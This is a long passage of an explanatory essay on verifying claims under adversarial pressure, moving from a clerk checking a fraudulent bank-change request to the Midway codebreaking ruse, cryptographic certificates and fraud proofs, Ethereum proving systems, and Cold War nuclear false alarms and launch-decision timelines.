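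None of these inspections happens today. The two sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia formally suspended them in February 2023 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

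### Checks that provoke a response

An intervention is a check that changes the situation in order to see the response. Calling the supplier is a mild intervention, because the clerk asks a question and learns from the answer. Reading an email's headers is passive observation, because it does not affect the email or its sender. Similarly, an inspector who examines a missile tries to leave it as she found it.

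Computers often use an intervention called challenge and response. Suppose the clerk's firm and the supplier agreed on a secret key years ago, when no thief was involved. The firm's computer now sends the supplier a fresh random number. The supplier's computer combines the number with the key, using a calculation that is practically impossible to reproduce without the key, and sends back the result. The firm's computer does the same calculation and compares the two results.

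The number has to be fresh because a thief may have recorded earlier exchanges. If the supplier proved its identity with a password, a thief who recorded one exchange could impersonate it. If the challenge is a random six-digit number, a thief who has recorded 1,000 different challenges and their answers has only a one-in-1,000 chance of having recorded the next one. Longer numbers make the chance negligible.

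A correct answer proves only that someone with the key took part. A thief who intercepts messages between the two computers can forward the challenge to the real supplier and return its answer to the firm. To prevent this, both computers can include the new bank account number in the calculation. If the supplier's computer uses the supplier's real account number and the firm's computer uses the thief's, the answers won't match.

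### "AF is short of water"

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers could read parts of the Japanese navy's messages and knew it was planning a major attack on a target the messages called "AF". Codebreakers in the Pacific had identified AF as Midway, an American island base northwest of Hawaii, but some analysts in Washington suspected it meant Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast. NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021) explains that Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had limited forces and could not commit them on a hunch.

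Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* describes how the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor settled whether "AF" meant Midway. Jasper Holmes, an analyst there who knew about Midway's water supply, proposed that the base report that its water equipment had broken down.

1. Pearl Harbor sent the order to Midway by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept.
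2. Midway sent an uncoded radio message to Hawaii complaining that it was short of water.
3. A Japanese listening station picked up the message and reported to Tokyo, in code, that AF had only enough water for two weeks.
4. American codebreakers in Melbourne intercepted the Japanese report and published a translation on May 22.

The false shortage served the same purpose as a fresh random number. Nobody had connected AF with a water shortage before, so a Japanese report linking the two was very unlikely to be a coincidence. If AF had meant Samoa, the Japanese report would have used a different name for the place with the shortage. If no report had appeared, the Americans would have learned almost nothing, because the Japanese might have missed the message or the codebreakers might have missed the report.

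The Center for Cryptologic History's *A Priceless Advantage* says there is no direct evidence of the ruse, although it prints the Japanese report. Parker, who also wrote that history, later heard from Donald Showers, a retired admiral who was sitting at the next desk when Holmes made his suggestion. Given an eyewitness and the intercepted report, the main story seems reliable.

The ruse's effect on Nimitz is easier to exaggerate. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Battle Midway* describes him as beginning to plan his ambush after the ruse succeeded. But the Center for Cryptologic History shows that on May 18 he had already hurried his carriers back to Pearl Harbor and moved his submarine search to the waters northwest of Midway. The answer didn't change his plan, but the ruse was still worth trying because a different answer might have, and because the confirmation ended the argument in Washington.

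### Why watching may not be enough

Passive observation can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same evidence. A thief with access to a supplier's email account and the supplier himself can both send an email with the right invoice attached, and the clerk couldn't tell which of them was writing even after a hundred more emails like it. An intervention can help if the thief and the supplier would respond differently. It also lets the checker choose when to check and what to ask, which gives the adversary less time to prepare.

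An observer who only listens is easy to deceive. Two days after the Midway translation appeared, General Douglas MacArthur proposed that American ships in the Coral Sea imitate the radio traffic of an aircraft carrier force. The Japanese intercepted the messages and reported that American carriers were still there, when the carriers were on their way to Midway or back at Pearl Harbor.

Too much fear of deception can be just as harmful. Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the defense of Alaska, received accurate intelligence about the coming Japanese attack on the Aleutian Islands. He suspected it was a trick to draw him westward, so he stationed his main force 400 miles south of his base at Kodiak.

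### What an intervention can cost

An intervention can warn the adversary, as the clerk's free email to the supplier did. It can also expose the source it depends on. If the Japanese had wondered why Midway was discussing its water supply on an open radio channel, they might have guessed that the Americans were reading their code. The Americans therefore risked all their later intelligence to identify one target. But waiting was also risky, because on May 27 the Japanese introduced a new cipher that made almost all later messages unreadable. If the Americans had waited another week for a safer way to identify AF, they might never have got an answer.

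An intervention can also harm innocent people. After a failed phone call, the chance that the request is genuine is still about 49%. If the clerk persuades the bank to freeze the new account, and a freeze costs an honest supplier $20,000, the expected harm to the supplier is about $9,700. The clerk can protect the firm just by not paying, so it makes more sense to report the suspicion and let the bank investigate before freezing the account.

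Some effects also can't be undone. The clerk could find out whether the new account belongs to the supplier by paying the full $200,000 and waiting to see whether the supplier complains. The answer would be reliable, but it would come after the thief had taken the money.

### Rules for the clerk

An intervention is worth making only if its value exceeds the resources it uses plus the harm it is expected to cause. That harm includes losses to other people, which the checker may not see or may prefer to ignore, so someone with a wider view should have to authorize the intervention. Holmes and his colleagues could judge whether the water message would identify AF, but Nimitz was responsible for everything else that a suspicious enemy might endanger, and all deception projects needed his approval. At the clerk's firm, a manager can approve a test payment, but only the supplier can authorize a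 search of its mailbox, though the clerk can ask the supplier to do the search.

An intervention is an experiment, and the checker runs it before she knows which explanation is true. A wrong guess does less harm if she can undo the effects. When she can't, she should look for a smaller version of the same test.

The harm should also be in proportion to the stakes, which are much smaller than the $200,000 invoice. Without any check, the clerk would abstain and lose $5,000. With perfect information, the clerk would pay every genuine request and refuse every false one, at an average loss of $500. No check on this invoice can therefore be worth more than $4,500. Paying in full to see what happens is far out of proportion, because its expected loss is $20,000.

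A trial payment of $10,000 has an expected loss of $1,000, which is within the limit but still wasteful. The clerk can learn just as much by sending one cent with a random code in the payment reference, then calling the supplier's known number and asking for the code. Someone at the supplier who says yes to every question could confirm a change of bank by mistake, but couldn't read out a code that had gone to a thief's account.

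Suppose this reduces the share of false requests that pass from 5% to 1%, but raises the share of genuine requests that fail from 10% to 15%, because the person who answers can't see the bank account. The call with the code is then worth $3,630, compared with $3,075 for the ordinary call. The extra $555 easily covers a cent and a few minutes' work. Before sending anything, though, the clerk should ask the supplier to read out its new account number, which costs nothing extra and may catch many of the same mistakes. Neither method helps if the thief controls both the phone line and the account.

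The clerk should read the headers and ask the bank first, because the thief can't see either check. The clerk should then make the call, and send the one-cent payment only if the answer leaves any doubt, because a thief watching the account may notice the payment. Replying to the suspicious email should come last, if at all. The firm should decide in advance which of these steps a clerk may take alone, because a manager who has to approve a one-cent payment may be in a meeting until after four o'clock.

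## Making a claim cheap to check

In most of the cases so far, the checker has done the work while the claimant waited. The checker can often shift much of that work to the claimant by acting only on claims that come with a certificate, material that lets others confirm the claim with far less work than finding the answer took.

### The factors of a number

Suppose a claimant says that 8,633 is not a prime number. A checker without help could divide it by each prime in turn, and would find a factor on the 24th attempt, at 89. If the claimant supplies the factors 89 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. For a 40-digit number with two 20-digit prime factors, trying each prime would take at least 200 quadrillion divisions, but a person could multiply the factors by hand in an hour or two. There are much faster ways to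 find factors, but no published method can factor well-chosen 600-digit numbers on today's computers.

The checker doesn't need to know how the claimant found the factors or what he wants. If the number is prime, a liar has no factors to supply, so no false claim can pass. The check therefore stays useful however large the possible loss is.

A missing certificate is much weaker evidence, because a claimant who can't produce factors may be lying or may have failed to find factors that exist.

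### What a proof checker leaves to people

A mathematical proof in a formal language is also a certificate. A program called a proof checker checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people can know the argument is valid without understanding it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean, of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about algebraic computation open since the late 1970s.

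People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose the clerk's firm wants a proof that its payment software never pays an account that nobody has approved. The programmer instead proves that "the software never pays an account marked *rejected*". Even if the proof is flawless, the software can still pay a thief's new account, which nobody has marked. Reading the statement takes far less time than reading the proof, but it includes reading the definitions of words like "account" and "pays".

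### Settling a dispute one step at a time

A checker can verify the result of a long computation without a certificate if several parties have done the computation and at least one of them is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak referee judging between competing parties to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned this idea into a practical protocol in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). In their protocol, a client gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

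The protocol uses bisection, repeatedly cutting the disputed stretch of the computation in half. For example, a computation might start from 7 and run for eight steps, each of which multiplies the number by 3 and keeps the last two digits.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest party | 7 | 21 | 63 | 89 | 67 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Dishonest party | 7 | 21 | 63 | 89 | 67 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 36 |

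The parties disagree about the final number, so the referee asks both for the number after step 4. Both answer 67, so they first disagree in the second half. After step 6, one has 3 and the other has 4. After step 5, both have 1. They therefore disagree only about step 6, and the referee does that step herself. Since 1 × 3 = 3, the claim of 36 is false.

The two sides always agree at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree at its end, whatever the dishonest party answers. The search therefore narrows to a single step where both sides start from the same number but reach different results, and the honest party is always right about that step.

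Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so 40 rounds are enough for 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion. A referee who can run a million steps a second would need nearly 13 days to repeat the whole computation, but she only has to compare 40 pairs of answers and run one step.

A real computer's memory may hold billions of numbers at each step, so the parties exchange hashes of the memory rather than its contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding two different sets of data with the same hash is practically impossible. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) uses a Merkle tree, which hashes every item in memory, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. To run the disputed step, the referee needs only the items that the step uses and the hashes that connect them to the root. If the memory holds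 a billion items, that is about 30 hashes for each item used.

Bisection works only if both sides accept the same starting point and the same rule for every step. The clerk can't use it to find out who owns a bank account, because no rule computes the answer. *Refereed Learning* adds that the known protocols don't seem to apply directly to black boxes, which a checker can study only by trying inputs and observing outputs.

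### Committing to the whole history

In the protocol of Canetti and colleagues, each party commits only to the final result. That is enough for two parties, but when there are more, an accomplice can sabotage a true claim. Suppose the dishonest party claims 36, while his accomplice joins the honest party in claiming 27, the right answer. When the referee asks for the number after step 4, the accomplice says 68 and the dishonest party truthfully says 67. Because they disagree, the referee searches the first half and finds that the accomplice is wrong at step 4. If she then threw out the claim of 27, only the false claim of 36 would be left.

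She can avoid this by disqualifying the person instead of the claim, as the original protocol does. But then the honest party must defend the true answer alone against an adversary who can enter under many names.

Nehab and Teixeira solve the problem by making each party commit to the whole history before the dispute begins. The party hashes the state of the computation after every step, builds a Merkle tree from these hashes and submits the root. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) describes a similar search through two such trees. In each round, the referee asks each party for the two hashes directly below the current one and checks that they combine to produce it. A party whose hashes fail this check loses at once. The referee then goes left if the parties' left-hand hashes differ and right if they don't, until she reaches the first step where the histories differ.

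An accomplice who has committed to the true history can no longer answer 68, because that answer won't match his root. He can refuse to answer, but anyone else who knows the true history can answer in his place, because the answers no longer depend on who gives them.

Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) point out in *Dave* that, when committing to a computation's history, updating the hash after a simple machine instruction takes several orders of magnitude more work than the instruction. Their protocol therefore divides the computation into much larger steps. The disputed step is then too big for the referee to run, so one of the parties must supply a certificate for it.

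### Proving the result in advance

Engineers call this kind of dispute a fraud proof because it exposes a false claim. Anyone can dispute a result during a fixed challenge period, and the system accepts the result as final if no one does. On Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers keep in agreement, this period is usually a week. A validity proof certifies that the claimant ran the whole computation correctly, so no challenge period is needed, but the claimant has to do much more work.

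In one family of validity proofs, the claimant encodes the record of the computation so that a single false step corrupts a large share of the encoded record. The claimant commits to this encoded record with a hash, and the checker then inspects a few random places in it. If a false step corrupts half the encoded record, the chance that 40 random checks all miss the damage is less than one in a trillion. Without the encoding, 40 random checks of a trillion steps would almost certainly miss a single false one.

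At least for Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, a single workstation can now prove each block's computation. As recently as 2024, Nehab and colleagues wrote that proving a computation that runs comfortably on a laptop would take a supercomputer. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time needed to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell 45-fold. By July 2026, a workstation with four graphics cards took an average of 5.0 seconds a block, and no more than 9.7 seconds for 99% of blocks, according to *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026). These last figures are the developer's own, for a preview version that it does not yet recommend for real use.

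Proving a computation still takes far more work than running it. For general programs, the cryptographer Ron Rothblum says it takes 10,000 to a million times as much, a range he takes from Justin Thaler. Specialized systems need much less. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents a research prototype for proving large batches of standard hash calculations, and Rothblum reports that the prototype takes less than 250 times the work of doing the calculations.

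If producing a proof takes as much work as running the computation 10,000 times, it reduces total work only when it saves more than 10,000 people from repeating the computation. If it takes as much work as 250 runs, a few hundred people are enough. A claimant with only one checker would usually do better to let her repeat the computation or call in a referee, unless the checker can't wait or can't do the work.

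| | Fraud proof | Validity proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's extra work | Hashing the history | 10,000 to a million times the computation, for general programs |
| Referee's work | Nothing without a dispute, or about 40 rounds and one step for a trillion steps | One short check |
| Delay | The challenge period, plus any dispute | The time needed to make the proof |
| Main requirement | An honest party who repeats the computation and can object in time | A proof system that nobody can cheat |

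Checking a validity proof isn't always faster than running the computation it proves. *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* (Neuder, 2026) notes that a current Ethereum block often takes less than 100 milliseconds to run, while its proof takes between 50 and 200 to check. Proofs save time on larger blocks. A block ten times the size would take about a second to run, but its proof would take only slightly longer to check than now. *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that Ethereum's validators, the computers that approve new blocks, were still running the transactions themselves.

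### When someone can forge the certificate

Nobody can find factors of a prime number other than 1 and itself, because none exist. Most validity proofs offer a weaker guarantee, that forging one would take an impractical amount of computing. Cryptographers measure that amount in bits, where each extra bit doubles it, and they usually aim for 128. The target is this high because a forger can make many attempts in private and submit only the one that passes, like the thief who drafts 100 emails and sends the most convincing.

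The estimate of how much work it takes to forge a proof can also be wrong. Kadianakis reports that researchers have disproved some of the mathematical conjectures behind popular proof systems, so a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. Forging a proof would then take about a million times less work than users believed.

A second family of proofs relies on elliptic curves, and the security of one widely used curve, BN254, came into question in December 2026. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between deposits and withdrawals of cryptocurrency, uses BN254 to confirm that someone withdrawing money made a deposit, without revealing which one. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) reports that the foundation told users to withdraw their money because the curve was no longer secure. Justin Drake, a researcher at the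 foundation, saw a material chance that a single forged proof could empty the service, which held about $444 million in its main pools. Tornado Cash can't switch to another curve because its developers wrote BN254 permanently into its code.

It is unclear how far the curve has weakened. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026), the Ethereum co-founder thinks BN254 offered about 78 bits of security before the latest discoveries and might now offer around 60. That drop would make forgery about 260,000 times easier. Buterin was relying partly on rumors. Charles Guillemet, of the wallet maker Ledger, replied that the 78-bit figure seems to rest on unreviewed estimates and leaves out the huge amount of memory an attack would need. The cryptographer Ariel Gabizon saw no reason why the old and new weaknesses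 should add up.

A broken certificate is worse for the checker than a weak phone call, because the share of false claims that pass can jump from practically zero to 100% for anyone able to forge one, while every check looks the same as before. She can limit the damage by not relying on a single certificate for everything she has at stake. Drake said that all the related networks he had reviewed had safeguards besides BN254, such as councils that watch withdrawals. Neuder expects Ethereum's validators to check several proofs of each block in case one proof system has a bug, though this helps only if the systems don't share a weakness.

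Even a proof system that hasn't been broken can prove the wrong thing. CoinTurk's *Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum’da hız yarışının bittiğini açıkladı* reports that Buterin has declared the race for faster proofs over and asked developers to focus on security. The first of his three goals is to show that the mathematics behind the proofs matches Ethereum's specification exactly.

### Where a message came from

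The clerk can ask the supplier for a digital signature, though not for a validity proof. The supplier signs a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature almost instantly. A valid signature is evidence of provenance, meaning where a message came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. As with the phone number, the firm must have obtained the public key before the suspicious email arrived.

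Suppose thieves can use stolen keys to sign 1% of false requests, and 40% of honest suppliers have never set up a signature. If the clerk pays signed requests and refuses the rest, the expected loss is $2,495, compared with $5,000 for abstaining. The signature is therefore worth $2,505, less than the $3,075 value of the phone call, although the signature stops far more frauds. If every honest supplier could sign, it would be worth $4,305. Requiring claimants to supply proof works badly when many honest ones can't, so the clerk should telephone about unsigned requests before refusing them.

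A signature shows that someone with the key sent a particular message. For a change of bank account, that is almost all the clerk needs to know, because the supplier has the right to decide where the firm should send the money. But if the supplier signs a statement that the goods left its warehouse undamaged, the clerk learns who made the statement but not whether it is true.

### Comparing the work of two audiences

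Luberisse (2025), in *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare*, proposes a measure of how unevenly tools like these spread the work of checking. For the same set of claims,

verification cost asymmetry = average cost for the adversary's population / average cost for the home population.

Most of the effort of checking a claim comes from the steps a person has to take. Home readers receive signed "fact bundles", which contain a claim, hashes of its sources and a record of how the claim depends on them. Software checks the signature, and the reader checks a few citations at random. Halving home readers' work doubles the ratio of everyone else's work to theirs, but so does doubling everyone else's work, which doesn't help home readers.

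Luberisse states two mathematical results and sketches a proof of each. Under the first, the reader's effort doesn't grow with the number of sources, and the chance that *k* random checks miss a false bundle is at most 1/2ᵏ. In the main example, readers make three checks, so that chance is at most one in eight. An outsider's forgery would already have failed the signature check, so the random checks matter mainly when the signing organization is careless or dishonest.

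The second result concerns readers who have no bundles and whose censors hide a fixed share of the sources. In the worst case, the number of comparisons these readers need grows with the square of the number of sources. Twenty sources make 190 pairs, and 40 make 780. This result is about telling honest claims from dishonest ones, while the first is about telling authentic bundles from altered ones, and Luberisse accepts that an authentic bundle may contain false claims. Readers can authenticate a government's signed statistics just as easily when the statistics are false as when they are accurate. The ratio between the work the two tasks require therefore can't show how much easier it has become to find out what is true.

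The claims about people rest on separate evidence. In a laboratory study with 240 participants, those with bundles judged a health claim in 4.2 seconds using 1.8 checking actions, while the others took 15.7 seconds and 12.3 actions. The ratios were about 4 to 1 in time and 7 to 1 in actions. Both groups were equally accurate, so the bundles saved effort without improving judgment. Luberisse also gives a "measured" ratio of 25 to 1, but it comes from an invented scenario in which one group takes 3 steps and the other is assumed to take 75. Preliminary field results range from 15 to 1 to 47 to 1, with the adversary's costs estimated partly by simulation.

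### Is checking easier than producing?

The history of the four-color theorem suggests that checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it, despite the impression certificates give. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map without giving two neighboring regions the same color. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Kempe had recolored two chains of regions at once. Either change is safe alone, but making both can give neighboring regions the same color. His argument proves only that five colors are enough.

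The theorem turned out to be true, and Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone. But an adversary who plants a flaw can choose one that readers tend to miss. If the flaw exploits a habit that experts all learned in training, asking a tenth expert may add little, because the tenth may miss it for the same reason as the first nine.

Checking is the easier task when the parties agree exactly what the claim means, a fixed rule separates good certificates from bad ones, and the adversary can't feasibly make a good certificate for a false claim. Factors and sound validity proofs meet these conditions. Kempe's claim was exact, but his proof was in ordinary prose, so each reader had to judge whether a step was convincing. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed the need for that judgment by completing a proof of the four color theorem that a computer could check. This proof took much more work to write, so more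 of the work fell to the person making the claim.

The sceptics are right when the checker has to use her judgment and the adversary chooses what she sees. This is common in fraud and espionage, where she may want to confirm that something is absent, such as an intruder in a supplier's mailbox. No short document can establish that. The adversary's evidence may even make the truth harder to find than if he had supplied none.

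Suppose the thief attaches 30 documents to his email to show that the new account belongs to the supplier, and one of them is forged. If each takes 20 minutes to examine, the clerk needs ten hours to check them all and will miss the four o'clock deadline. A call to the supplier takes an hour and, if the clerk would overlook the forgery half the time, misses a tenth as many frauds as the full review. The clerk should make the call and leave the attachments unopened.

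## How long a decision can wait for verification

The clerk left the thief's attachments unopened because of the four o'clock deadline. Even without a deadline, another hour of checking would at some point have stopped being worth the delay.

### Three measures of delay

The available time is the deadline minus the time needed to act. If a transfer is due by 4:00 and takes 15 minutes to make, the clerk has to stop checking at 3:45. The best delay ends when one more minute of checking would do as much harm as good. Tolerable latency is the longest delay that leaves the checker no worse off than deciding at once.

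Suppose the expected loss from error starts at 200 and falls to 200·exp(−*t*/10) after *t* minutes of checking. Each minute of delay adds a loss of 4.

| Minutes of checking | Expected loss from error | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 5 | 121 | 20 | 141 |
| 10 | 74 | 40 | 114 |
| 16 | 40 | 64 | 104 |
| 30 | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 50 | 1 | 200 | 201 |

After *t* minutes, another minute of checking reduces the loss from error by about 20·exp(−*t*/10) and adds 4 to the loss from delay. These amounts are equal when *t* = 10 ln 5, so the best delay is about 16 minutes. The total loss returns to 200, its value with no checking, just before the 50th minute, which is the tolerable latency. By then almost no risk of error remains, but the loss from delay has offset the entire benefit of checking.

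The checker should use all the available time if it is shorter than 16 minutes, and a deadline longer than that makes no difference.

If the initial loss from error doubles to 400, tolerable latency doubles to 100 minutes, but the best delay rises only to 23. If waiting loses 8 per minute instead of 4, the best delay falls to 9 minutes and tolerable latency to 22. If waiting loses 20 or more per minute, checking isn't worth starting.

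Some checks, such as the clerk's phone call, reveal nothing until they finish, so there is no best moment to stop partway. The call is worth $3,075 and costs $50, and late payment costs $1,000 a working day. If nobody answers today, waiting for the supplier to pick up is worthwhile for up to about three working days. This limit is the same whether the supplier is on holiday or a thief is blocking the line.

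### Seven minutes for the president

In a missile attack, waiting does almost no harm until the warheads arrive, when a country may lose all the missiles it keeps in silos on land. The United States therefore keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles after it detects an attack but before the warheads land, which is called launch under attack or launch on warning.

Blair (2019), a former launch officer for America's silo-based Minuteman missiles, sets out the launch procedure minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*.

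| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
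| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews confirm the order and transmit launch signals |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The last missile must leave by minute 27, ten minutes after the president's decision, so the president must decide by minute 17. Detection, assessment and the briefing take ten of those 17 minutes, which leaves the president seven. The radar evidence arrives during those seven minutes, perhaps with only two left.

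Other estimates of how long a president would have to decide on a nuclear launch vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, says six minutes or less in some cases, after a briefing that may last only 30 seconds. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, puts it at two or three minutes at best.

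A missile from a nearby submarine can arrive in 15 minutes. If acting takes ten of those minutes, five are left for verification, and they run out before anyone has briefed the president. A 1981 Pentagon study considered a faster attack, in which submarine missiles would hit the command system three and a half minutes after the first one left the water. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the study found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to get a launch order out.

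### Two kinds of sensor

American warning officers look for agreement between two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars track the missile as a solid object. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and describe it as critical to the system's design. Something that imitates a rocket's heat is unlikely to look like a missile on radar as well.

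On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported several American missile launches that its ground radars did not confirm. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass on the alert because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. His reasoning was sound, but it would have supported the alarm if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles.

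A second sensor can make an alarm much more reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a surprise attack in any year is one in 1,000. Satellites and radars each detect every attack, and each also gives one ten-minute false alarm a year. An alarm from the satellites alone then has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If the two systems fail independently, their false alarms will overlap about once in 26,000 years, so an alarm from both at once has a 96% chance of being real.

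Now suppose that once a century a fault in a shared computer makes both systems appear to report an attack. The chance that a joint alarm is real drops to 9%. Improving either sensor would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the false joint alarms come from the computer. In 1979 and 1980, the most serious American false alarms came from false data in computers, while the sensors were working normally.

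### Eighteen months of warning conferences

When a warning arrives, officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference to decide whether it could be a threat to North America. If so, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and may take steps to protect American forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted all the conferences held from January 1979 to June 1980.

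| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, for a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Possible threats came up about every four days, but only four threat assessment conferences took place in 18 months. The system can use sensors that give many false alarms because the early conferences are quick and take little effort. Senior officials spend time only on the few warnings that duty officers can't dismiss.

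On October 3, 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, got a call at four in the morning about a launch off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union launched four real missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two threat assessment conferences took place after the warning system's computers falsely reported an attack, although the sensors had detected nothing.

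### November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. It also appeared on screens at other command posts. Ten fighters took off. The plane from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, he wrote, officers at two other command posts had noticed that the data were inconsistent with a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false, and no nuclear forces went on higher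 alert.

Other accounts are less reassuring. Forden says that Minuteman launch centers received a preliminary warning, and Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six. The difference matters because, on Blair's timetable, officers would be contacting the president by the eighth minute. Brown also had an interest in reassuring Carter. But nobody disputes that the satellites and radars showed no attack, and that this ended the alarm.

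The cause is still uncertain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a test of NORAD's computers and somehow reached the regular display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure or tell whether a person or a computer had caused it.

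### The night of June 3, 1980

Seven months later, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test the lines, using the same format as a real warning but with zero missiles. The screens showed two missiles, then 200, and different posts saw different numbers. Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong, because the numbers made no sense and the sensors showed no missiles.

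This was probably also the night when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought the country was under attack. Odom woke him at about three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and he used some of the remaining time to wait for confirmation. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom told him the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 9, but Kimball dates it to June 3. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while Forden puts the November one shortly before nine in the morning.

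Bomber crews started their engines within minutes of the June alarm. Hart and Goldwater defend this as prudent, because bombers on the ground have very little time to escape an attack and the crews could shut their engines down again. A reversible step like this gives officers more time to verify an alarm, since bombers that survive can still retaliate later. But the other side may notice the preparations and react to them.

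NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer contained missile counts. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with data taken directly from the sensors before alerting crews, except under certain conditions. The check leaves crews less time to escape, but it can stop a false alarm that starts in NORAD's computers.

### The case for prompt launch

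Supporters of prompt launch argue mainly that it makes an attack less likely. In 1970 Brown, not yet defense secretary, wrote that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet strike on American silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, thought the Soviet Union would be able to see that the missiles could be launched in time. He also thought that if deterrence failed, the president would not have to absorb the attack and respond with whatever was left.

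The government can get this benefit without promising to launch early. In 1975, analysts at the RAND research institute wanted the ability to launch early, so that no enemy would dare assume the missiles would still be in their silos, but they opposed announcing early launch as a policy. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure of what it would do. As in the inspection game, the threat works by changing what the opponent expects, so its value doesn't appear in any calculation that treats the chance of an attack as fixed.

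### The case for waiting

Critics of prompt launch would wait to launch until nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack. That check is almost impossible to fool, but the country may lose the missiles in its silos by waiting for it.

Odom wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also thought an early launch would achieve little, because many of its targets would be empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official who worried more than most about a Soviet first strike, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. A 1978 Pentagon study conceded that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but argued that he shouldn't have to.

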